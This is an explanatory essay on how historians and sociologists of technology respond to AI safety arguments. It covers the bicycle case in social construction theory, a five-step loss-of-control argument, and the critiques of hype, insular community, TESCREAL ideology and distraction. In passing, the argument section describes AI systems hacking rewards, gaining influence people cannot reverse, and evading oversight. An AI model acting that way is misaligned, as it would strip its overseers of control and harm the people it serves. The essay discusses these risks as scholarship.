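# How historians and social scientists of technology receive AI safety arguments

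## The audience, the argument and the words in dispute

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, and especially at keeping people in control of very capable ones. Many who work on it consider losing that control an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Historians and sociologists of technology have spent decades studying how machines are developed and what effects they have, and many of them distrust the argument that AI poses such a risk. They see in it technological determinism (roughly, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt), hype, or a claim of a sudden break with history, which they have learned from their research to doubt.

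Suppose an AI safety researcher and a historian of technology share a panel. He says that the leading laboratories are in a race, that none of them can risk stopping, and that the systems they end up building may be beyond anyone's control. She answers that people make technologies, and asks who is paying for this one and who gains if the public believes it can't be stopped. It sounds to him as if she is refusing to look at the machines, so he shows a chart of rising test scores. She tells him the chart is a familiar kind, a smooth line that somebody has drawn through selected points. He concludes that she thinks the systems aren't improving, which she never said, and she concludes that he thinks nobody could stop them, although he came to the panel to ask people to slow down.

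Published statements diverge in much the same way. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the outlooks of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the standpoint of the communities it affects. MIRI treats technological progress as a dangerous process that will probably end in catastrophe. DAIR rejects the premise that technology is ever autonomous or politically neutral, and asks whose needs it serves. Both agree that AI is transformative, so debating whether it "matters" would not address their disagreement.

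The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks) will transform society is mostly a disagreement about history. They single out whether intelligence is possible without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what course technological development tends to take. Computer scientists have no special authority on the last two questions. But Fisher and Severini probably overstate the case for some parts of the dispute. For instance, people can measure whether AI systems speed up the work of AI researchers.

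### Who the audience is

Historians of technology work mostly from the records of particular machines, firms and users. Many of the sociologists who study technology belong to science and technology studies (STS), a field in which sociologists, historians, anthropologists and philosophers examine how people make and use science and technology. STS grew out of several disciplines from the 1960s on and began studying technology in earnest in the mid-1980s.

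Scholars from neighbouring fields, including Fisher and Severini, now write about AI with similar instincts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) applies sociology to scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis in the history and philosophy of science, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, help shape what the models appear to be. Anyone who holds that view will not treat the researcher's chart as a neutral measurement.

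In these fields, "critical" describes a method, and a critical scholar need not be hostile. She asks what a technology's promoters take for granted, whose interests the usual story serves, and what could have happened instead. A scholar who calls something socially constructed is claiming that it could have turned out differently, and often also thinks it should change. Outsiders therefore tend to hear the phrase as an accusation.

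The same training makes people wary of some common stories. In one, a lone inventor produces a finished device on a known date. In another, each device improves on the last along what looks in hindsight like the only possible path. In a third, a single machine overturns a society, and a historian will want to know who used it, when, and what they gave up for it. Jedlička connects this wariness with an old distinction between nomothetic inquiry, which looks for laws and trends, and idiographic inquiry, which studies the singular event and its setting. An AI safety researcher who extrapolates a trend is doing nomothetic work, while most historians have made their careers in idiographic work, where trends reverse and a single event can permanently change what follows.

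A rule that the sociologist David Bloor proposed for his field also causes a good deal of misunderstanding. As Pinch and Bijker (1984) describe it in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, sociologists should study the causes of a belief without regard to whether it is true, and explain true and false beliefs in the same way. In their example, a sociologist should not explain the acceptance of X-rays by pointing to nature and then explain belief in N-rays, which physicists reject, by pointing to their discoverer's vanity. A sociologist who asks where the AI safety argument came from and who funds it may therefore be treating it as she would a belief she holds herself. But explaining why people believe something doesn't settle whether they are right, and AI safety researchers can fairly ask for an answer to that as well.

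### The bicycle

Social construction of technology is the view that social groups settle what a technology becomes, so it could have turned out otherwise. Pinch and Bijker built this view largely on the history of the bicycle. Riders in the days of the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, saw many serious rivals, among them the Xtraordinary of 1878, the Facile of 1879 and the Club Safety of 1885. The familiar account treats the Ordinary as an awkward stage on the way to the "safety bicycle" that people ride today, which Pinch and Bijker call a "retrospective distortion". Makers sold some of the rival machines commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which is prominent in the familiar account because of its rear chain drive, was a commercial failure.

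To explain why some bicycle designs died and others survived, they start from "relevant social groups", whose members share one set of meanings for the machine. Next they ask what problems each group had with it, since a difficulty counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one. They then collect the competing solutions to each problem, which could be technical, legal or moral (one answer to the difficulty of riding in skirts was for people to accept women in trousers). The Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle, was ridden for sport by "young men of means and nerve", while convention kept women on tricycles. Anti-cyclists threw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, describes the Ordinary as an "Unsafe machine" to women and a "Macho machine" to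 the young men. Scholars in the field call this difference in meaning interpretative flexibility.

The flexibility ends in what they call closure, when the groups come to see a problem as solved. Sometimes an advertiser simply claims that it is, as the makers of the Facile did when they promised "almost absolute safety" on a machine that engineers knew to be risky. Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, the public found the tyre ugly, and most engineers thought it a monstrosity. When it was first raced, spectators laughed until it beat every rival, and before long no serious racer used anything else. The tyre won acceptance as a way to go faster, which was not the problem Dunlop had set out to solve. On this view, the invention of the safety bicycle was a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898, rather than a single event in 1884.

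Lecturers still teach from the case. *The Social Construction*, a page for students at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes the development of the air tyre and refers readers to a published exchange in which Clayton disputes the approach with its two founders. A handout from NC State (2024) compares technology to "silly putty" and says the winning design is the one whose backers can best impose their vision.

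That comparison claims more than the bicycle case supports. Social groups decided that speed was what counted, and they could have decided otherwise, but they did not decide which tyre was faster on the track. Pinch and Bijker themselves describe their model as mainly heuristic, a way of bringing out what a straight-line history hides. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a sympathetic critique published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 2002, finds explanatory difficulties in the approach and draws on organisational sociology and political economy to address the structural influences on design. Rivalry between firms or between states is one such influence, so scholars in this tradition have tools for examining a claim about an AI race, if the claim is precise enough.

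### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about loss of control comes in many versions. Its core runs as follows.

1. Competition among companies and among states keeps AI capabilities rising.
2. AI systems speed up AI research itself, so the rise may accelerate.
3. Systems come to act with autonomy on goals that their developers cannot fully specify or check.
4. Such systems could gain influence that people cannot afterwards take back.
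5. Safeguards must therefore exist before the systems do.

Fisher and Severini trace the opening steps to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who in 1993 named three causes of a coming transformation: constantly accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Vinge thought these made the outcome inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a weaker claim, that the outcome is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. The five steps above follow Bostrom's version, with its "may" and "could". Fisher and Severini doubt that writers who adopt this version have entirely given up the older sense that the outcome is inevitable, and historians will be alert to it.

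Step 3, on autonomy and goals, draws more on engineering. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that turned philosophical worries into technical problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work that is too large or too hard for people to check. On the loss of influence in step 4, Jedlička distinguishes older scenarios, in which AI systems seize control quickly, from newer ones of "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over work, culture and administration piece by piece until institutions no longer serve them and nobody can reverse the process.

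The argument depends on some steps more than others. If AI fails to speed up AI research, the rise may be steadier and leave more time, but the rest of the argument survives. Irreversibility matters more. Societies usually learn to govern a technology after it has caused harm, as when manufacturers sold cars for decades before governments made them fit seat belts. Step 5 puts the rules first, which is justified only if people could not take the influence back. Anti-cyclists could stop a bicycle with a stick, and the argument needs a reason to think that nothing comparable would work on a sufficiently capable AI system.

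### Where the objections land

The charge of determinism is directed mainly at step 1, because "competition keeps capabilities rising" can sound as if no one chooses anything. Fisher and Severini add that believing in AI's transformative power itself creates pressure to be first. Jedlička draws a parallel with a classic example from sociology, a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. This is a good objection to treating the race as a fact of nature, but a weaker one to the claim that a race exists, since the bank really does fail. It also suggests a different remedy, because if beliefs help to drive the competition, changing them might slow it.

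Objections about speed rely on two terms from economic history. A general-purpose technology is one with uses across most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity or computing. Its users usually have to reorganise their work, and often invent further devices, before they benefit much from it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a society, as distinct from its invention. A laboratory can demonstrate a new capability long before most firms or households change what they do. Some scholars regard AI as a "normal technology", meaning one more general-purpose technology to govern like earlier ones. They use these ideas to dispute the acceleration in step 2 and the unstated inference from what a system can do (step 3) to the influence it holds (step 4).

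Other critics dispute what kind of thing AI is. Some see a large language model as a "social technology", which organises relations among people as a market or a bureaucracy does. They think step 3 goes wrong by attributing goals to the system itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of model performance, criticises the same step using safety science. It rejects general questions about risk "from AI" on the grounds that accidents arise when components interact inside a particular sociotechnical system, meaning a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it. It also faults AI safety for assuming that AI is wholly new and that the concepts of safety need reinventing, which bears on the kind of safeguard that step 5 calls for. Many advocates of the five steps make this assumption, but the steps do not require it, and dropping it would change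 little in their argument.

Jedlička objects to step 4 on the grounds that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In the two he examines most closely, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and change course, which might avert the loss of control. He does not present this as reassurance, because he thinks some of the worst disruption could come from the social struggle that people start because they expect advanced AI.

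The charge of hype is aimed at the people who make the argument more than at any one step, and it usually comes with a complaint about priorities, which is aimed at step 5. The background to both is the split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". By Roytburg and Miller's account, AI ethics draws on STS, applied ethics and critical theory (social thought that examines how institutions and ideas sustain power), and it studies bias, accountability and other harms that deployed systems already cause. AI safety descends from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a strong influence from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People on the ethics side argue that attention to speculative catastrophe diverts money and talent from people whom AI is harming now, and people on the safety side reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into engineering. The two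 camps rarely work together. In 6,442 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within a camp, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between camps. However, the sorting rests largely on keywords, and by the same method 51% of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords. The sample also leaves out the books and journals in which historians and most sociologists publish. The study is still good evidence of a divide among computer scientists, and it helps explain why a historian who knows AI mainly through the ethics literature may already have the dispute in mind when they meet the safety argument.

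A researcher who brings the five steps to this audience should state them in a form that its members can test. For step 1, that means naming the competitors and the conditions under which they would slow down. For step 4, it means naming what people would be unable to take back, and why. Restating the steps this way may well change the argument, and the researcher should drop any step that nobody can put in such terms. Critics should answer each step as stated, even where it resembles a story they have criticized before.

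## What historians and sociologists of technology say about AI safety and its advocates

A critic can object to the people making the argument without disputing any of its five steps. Suppose the historian on the panel responds to the researcher's talk by saying that the AI companies must love it. She may mean that he has mistaken their sales claims for facts, that he belongs to a small circle whose members fund, train and cite one another, that his worries come from a philosophy she finds repugnant, or that his scenario takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Evidence that answers one of these complaints does little to answer the others. Data on capabilities, for example, would not address a complaint about his funders, so he should first ask which she meant.

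### Hype

In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel gave the complaint about sales claims its usual name, "criti-hype". He meant criticism that accepts promoters' account of what a technology can do but predicts horrors instead of wonders. He mainly criticised writers who believed social media companies' boasts about steering behaviour, and scholars in fields like his own who studied the ethics of new technologies on the assumption that these would change everything. He thought these scholars neglected the duller problems of technologies that people already use. He adopted the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that people would be lucky to have. AI safety was not Vinsel's main target, but Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think regulators need to know whether loss of control to AI is a wishful worry.

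The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is similarly suspicious of the field's name. John McCarthy coined it in a proposal, written with three colleagues, for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. Bender considers it to have been a marketing term from the start, one that made diverse problems attractive to a funder and distinguished the proposal from cybernetics, the neighbouring work of Norbert Wiener. The term now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend films and generate text. She argues that selling these separate systems under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything, though they were built for different purposes. She adds that researchers have overpromised before, and that funders cut their funding in the United States after a critical report in 1966 and in Britain after another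 in 1973.

Historians may find even this beginning too neat, since *An introduction to the history of AI* lists the invention of AI at Dartmouth among the field's "origin myths". But an AI safety researcher can accept most of what Bender says. The five steps do not depend on "AI" naming one thing, though it would help to say which systems the researcher means. Her description fits large language models less well than it fits a protein-folding program. A single language model can translate, write software and work through mathematical problems, and companies connect such models to other programs so that they can act on the results.

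The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is central to the companies' pitch to investors, and that people who warn of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It says their warnings make flawed systems sound all-powerful, feed the idea of an arms race with China, and reduce the policy debate to a choice between going faster and going slower. The institute cites a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also cites a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. These are good reasons to distrust the term, but weaker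 evidence about danger, because the survey recorded forecasts about one method, made before the current systems existed, and a system could cause serious harm without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

There is historical support for the claim that warnings about AI have helped the companies selling it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with helping to motivate the founding of OpenAI. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder also pays for much AI safety work.) It also quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests advanced AI models. If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, one might think that something was going wrong. AI company leaders have since used the warning themselves, whereas tobacco companies hid the danger of their product. Transformer's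 *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes "safety-washing", in which a company announces that its technology could be catastrophic and then presents itself as the responsible builder who must build it first.

However, the worry is older than the market. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance drew nearer as machines became more capable. Wiener was not selling AI, and on Bender's account McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to distance themselves from him. Advocates also differ in what they ask for. Chief executives who warn of catastrophe usually go on to argue that their own companies should continue, while MIRI demands a global "off switch", which is hard to explain as marketing.

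Even if the researcher is sincere, Vinsel's description still fits him if his only evidence that capabilities keep rising (step 1) comes from the companies' own announcements. He can answer it with results that the companies did not produce and could not veto. A seller's interest in exaggerating gives the historian a reason to check what a system can do, but she can't conclude that the system does very little until she has checked.

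### A closed community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, is the study that sociologists are most likely to cite here. It examines how people who work on AI safety form and maintain a community, a question sociologists also ask about physicists or biologists. It analyses four places where the community produces knowledge and recruits members: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority) and the study of existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group that reads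 *Superintelligence*, moves on to the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted to the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community behind her major decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

Money helped the community grow. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave grants to the community's organisations, media and research in 2022. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Its most prominent funder today is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which by Transformer's count has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The same few donors pay for many programmes that train new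 researchers. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from the community's funding and recruiting organisations. An outsider could see a conflict of interest in these ties even if everyone involved is honest.

Many AI safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a site for the rationalist community (people who try to reason better, often about AI), or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, an author needs the trust of existing members, and working in the field professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons non-academic colleagues gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues, including that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

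Forecasting and prizes are harder to classify as closed. In 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's fundamental assumptions about the future of AI. The plan included a panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who would judge how informative the work was. After the bankruptcy he wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Open Philanthropy then ran its own contest and, according to the page for the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, gave $225,000 to six winning entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, counts 135 submissions and invites further challenges to the funder's views. He also announces a separate $75,000 award for the report on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters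 had rated extinction from AI much less likely than the specialists did. Sects do not usually pay for criticism of their beliefs, but the funder also chose the questions, and a historian might ask how many of the entrants came from outside the community.

People inside the field make the same complaint about insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked what big mistakes the community had made, the interviewees named, among other mistakes, insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, and helping to drive the race between companies. The sample lacked some key organisations, and people who agree to such interviews may be more self-critical than their colleagues. Even so, a fair number of people in the field see insularity as a problem.

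The AI safety community's isolation has causes other than a taste for secrecy. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". American federal agencies had little interest in funding it, computing costs outgrew university budgets, and journals were too slow for people who expected dramatic change within a few years. Universities kept the community out for a decade, so it naturally built its own institutions. Its isolation still carries dangers. Transformer quotes researchers who fear a repeat of the 1970s studies of ape language, in which scientists who badly wanted to see a result tended to see it.

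In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and leave parallel ones aside, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Roytburg and Miller found that papers on AI ethics and papers on AI safety form separate networks of co-authors, which suggests that both camps are insular. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on the ideologies of AI. The issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf, argue in *Introduction for the special issue* (2024) that the power and wealth of a few industrialists restrict what computer scientists can say in their own publications. A sociologist who follows Bloor's rule of treating true and false beliefs alike would want to study the community around that issue as well.

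Retellings can also be harsher than the research. The hosts of the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* introduce the field as one "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and say that much of it comes from American hostility to China. The published study argues, more carefully, that the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge, and that anyone evaluating those claims needs to understand how.

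### Ideology

The best-known account of where the convictions come from is the "TESCREAL" thesis of Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. The letters stand for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform everything
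- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines
- rationalism, the movement around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* offers an explanation for why AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind this goal go back to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and that the tradition's discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety, and they urge researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

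The genealogy has a basis in fact. Most of the seven labels fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky at some point in their careers, and *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by genetic selection. Critics doubt that the label explains much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the beliefs only loosely connected and questions whether grouping them is informative. A blog post, *Against TESCREALISM*, argues that the method could discredit anything, because one can always draw up a set that contains the thing one dislikes together with several bad things. This is a sound objection to concluding that an idea is false because of the ideas it is grouped with. It is less effective against the history, since Gebru and Torres can point to the same people moving from one of these movements to another.

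A bigger problem for the thesis is that people inside the bundle disagree sharply about what to do. Some want to build AGI as fast as possible and others want to forbid it, so belonging to the bundle is weak evidence that someone accepts the five steps. Studies of AI narratives can have the same problem. Bareis and colleagues write that Vice President JD Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Yet *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, represents the opposite outlook with Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which treats regulation as the enemy and caution as irrational.

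Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto with one text from MIRI and one from DAIR. For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses in it, what role it gives to science, and how much choice it leaves people. In MIRI's text, survival comes first, and drastic international control is the only way to secure it. Andreessen treats entrepreneurs as heroes and success in the market almost as moral proof. DAIR wants communities to have the right to refuse a technology even when it works. Oldenburg and Papyshev find a form of determinism in all three texts, because each presents a bad future as settled unless people adopt its author's remedy. The finding therefore applies to DAIR, a critic of AI safety, as well as to MIRI. It may partly reflect the choice of manifestos, which people write to create urgency, and one text per camp can't represent everyone in it.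 Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open how such ideas reach policymakers.

Bareis and colleagues read far more widely, reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 publications, and removed duplicates and irrelevant results. At least two of the three reviewers read every paper in the near-final set. They report that the literature is fragmented and contains many bold, poorly supported claims. A considerable share of the papers defined dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness or sentience, and one dated the start of a new epoch to when machines become self-conscious. Few discussed infrastructure, the power of large technology companies, or politics.

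AI safety researchers can fairly object that the search did not quite capture their literature. It looked for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so it would miss a technical paper on reward hacking that never uses them. It also covered only peer-reviewed articles, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the debate runs mostly through blogs, books and commentaries. And none of the five steps requires a machine to be conscious. The criticism that the argument neglects politics is more serious. Step 1 is about how companies and states behave, and step 4 is about how people come to depend on systems that they can't remove. An argument that doesn't cover who owns the data centres, or which officials would hand over which decisions, leaves out much of what it needs to show.

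### When the origin of an argument matters

An unpleasant intellectual ancestor, an exclusive forum or money from a cryptocurrency exchange can't make any of the argument's five steps false. Similarly, a person who sells fire alarms may be right that a building is unsafe, and a visitor who can inspect the wiring doesn't need to consider the seller. Most historians know this, and a researcher who accuses one of them of a logical error has often misunderstood her.

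Most people can't inspect advanced AI for themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust those who warn about it. How much a warning should move them depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. For example, a listener might put the odds that a new model is dangerous at one to four. If a company that benefits from seeming powerful would warn in 80% of cases where the model is dangerous and 60% of cases where it isn't, its warning multiplies the odds by 80/60, raising them only to one to three. If an outside auditor would warn in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones, its warning multiplies the original odds by eight, to two to one. These figures are made up, but they show that a speaker's interests can greatly affect how much a warning should count without settling whether the model is dangerous.

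Independence matters for the same reason. A second auditor who examines the model separately adds evidence, but twenty colleagues who agree after reading the first auditor's post add hardly any. The research on closed communities is most useful as a reason for outsiders to count agreement within AI safety as fewer independent opinions than it appears to represent. The same applies to agreement among contributors to a special issue.

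The origin of a claim sometimes makes it more credible. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. A general warning from a chief executive is easy to make, but if these accounts are accurate, a specific and embarrassing result that gets through such a review deserves more weight than a suspicious outsider would give it. Historians who dismiss both as marketing therefore discard some of the better evidence.

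The community's origins would matter less if outsiders checked its results, but this seems to be rare so far. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the technical problem of keeping a system's objectives compatible with human values. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded this small pilot alone, and his 95% confidence interval allows a true rate of up to 27.8%. Nine of the ten papers openly discussed their own limitations, which is evidence against the view that the community hears no doubts. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. Gebru and Torres make a similar point about testing AGI, and the two sides could discuss it without settling anything about eugenics.

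### Distraction

The remaining complaint is about the argument's effect, and someone who believes all five steps could still make it. Bareis and colleagues describe critics who would shift research, regulation and money from loss of control to the monopoly power of technology companies, public dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. AI Now adds that the prospect of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about systems already in use.

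Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total from the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it causes now, such as biased decisions, or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but their concern about present harms did not fall. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

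This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry that existential risk uses up. It doesn't show what happens after years of coverage, because each participant saw a few headlines on one occasion. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test the version of the charge that scholars of technology care about most, which concerns decision-makers such as ministers and foundations. A survey participant can call two problems very serious, but a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with one budget, has to choose between them.

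The evidence on policy is thinner and mixed. In 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament. A Californian bill co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with extinction, proposed safety tests for advanced models. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think such proposals pulled the American debate towards speculative threats. But according to *The Stories We Govern By*, scholarship on present harms informed the EU's AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute studies loss of control alongside bias, misuse and societal resilience. None of these cases shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

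Funding raises the same difficulty. The $205 million from Coefficient Giving would not necessarily have gone to research on bias otherwise. Effective altruism spent its early years largely on causes such as malaria nets, and its donors came to AI because they feared a catastrophe, so without that fear some of the money might have gone to nets. To show that AI safety displaces work on present harms, a critic would need to find funders or agencies that moved money or staff from that work to AI safety, or compare bodies that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not.

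Some AI safety advocates have the opposite worry. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement that took up everybody's concerns, from data centres to child safety, might end up dropping existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will listen to whichever organised groups turn up, and that the cause is too weak to win alone. Transformer supports him with a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Given those figures, existential risk seems unlikely to crowd out much else in the public's mind, though it may still do so in a ministry or a foundation.

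The researcher can partly answer the complaint by saying what his proposed safeguards would do for people whom AI is already harming. For instance, a rule that gives outside auditors access to a company's models could help expose both biased decisions and attempts to evade oversight. If a safeguard would help only in a catastrophe, he should say so and explain why it is worth the resources.

| Objection | A question that identifies it | What would answer it |
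|---|---|---|
| Hype | "Would you take the claim more seriously if the evidence came from someone with nothing to sell?" | Results on named systems that the companies neither produced nor could veto; from the critic, evidence that the claimed abilities are missing |
| Closed community | "Would it help if people outside the field had checked this and reached the same result?" | Independent replication and audits, disclosure of funding, and replies to outside critics in venues that they read |
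| Ideology | "If someone with quite different values made the same argument, would you still reject it?" | A version of the argument that does not need longtermism or transhumanism, with its value judgements stated openly; from the critic, the step that depends on the ideology |
| Distraction | "If the risk were real, would you still want people to spend less time on it?" | Evidence on whether budgets, staff and legislative time actually moved, and safeguards that also reduce present harms |

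## What technological determinism means and what the historical record says of it

The charge of technological determinism concerns what an argument claims, whoever makes it. It is hard to answer because the phrase covers several claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the rest:

- Technology follows a fixed sequence, so any society that keeps inventing will take much the same path.
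- Technology is beyond anyone's control, because nobody is in a position to steer or stop it.
- Technology causes social change, by altering how people work, govern and live.
- People believe one or more of these things, and act on the belief.

A historian can accept that technology causes social change and deny that it follows a fixed sequence. She might think, for example, that the printing press transformed Europe and that its invention owed a good deal to luck. Writers who make claims about control also need to specify whose control they mean. A British factory hand in the 1840s could do nothing about the railways, but Parliament could refuse to authorise a line.

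The political scientist Bruce Bimber divided the subject differently in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990). In the normative sense, technology dominates a society because its members have replaced their other standards of judgement with efficiency and productivity. In the "unintended consequences" sense, people cannot control technology because they cannot foresee its effects. In the nomological (law-like) sense, technology develops by a logic independent of culture, and society has to adapt to each new stage. Bimber argued that only the nomological sense counts as technological determinism, because the normative sense describes a cultural choice and many things besides technology have unintended consequences. By this strict test even Marx was not a technological determinist, and few of the people whom scholars accuse of determinism today would be.

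Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, sort determinist theories into four types, according to whether they take an objective or a subjective view of the world and whether they stress regulation or radical change. Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, separates optimistic from critical determinists. Swer's division concerns values more than facts. Van de Poel points out in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* that people who expect technology to bring progress and people who expect it to bring tyranny can agree completely that it develops by its own laws.

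### Heilbroner's "soft determinism"

The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote the defence of determinism that historians of technology know best, *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. The remark led him to ask whether technology evolves in a necessary order and how a given technology shapes the society that uses it.

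He thought that the order was necessary, and that the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society has to master steam before it can build hydroelectric plants, and master electricity before it can use nuclear power. He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology makes few sudden leaps; for example, nobody in 1700 tried to extract power from the atom. Scientists can also predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades ahead, which would be odd if inventions arrived at random.

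He saw two constraints behind this evidence. Inventors can't get far ahead of what people know, and they can't build what their suppliers are unable to make. Watt and Boulton understood steam well enough but struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder, because the machine-tool industry barely existed. Developing such industries takes capital, which accumulates slowly.

Heilbroner admitted that this was no proof, and that he knew of no empirical studies to build on. The constraints he described show that some inventions have to wait for others, but they don't show that the later ones must follow. A society needs advanced metalworking to build a nuclear reactor, but it won't necessarily build one just because it has the metalworking. Simultaneous discovery has a similar weakness as evidence. If two people invent the same device in the same decade, the device was evidently possible by then,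 but other devices that nobody invented may have been possible too.

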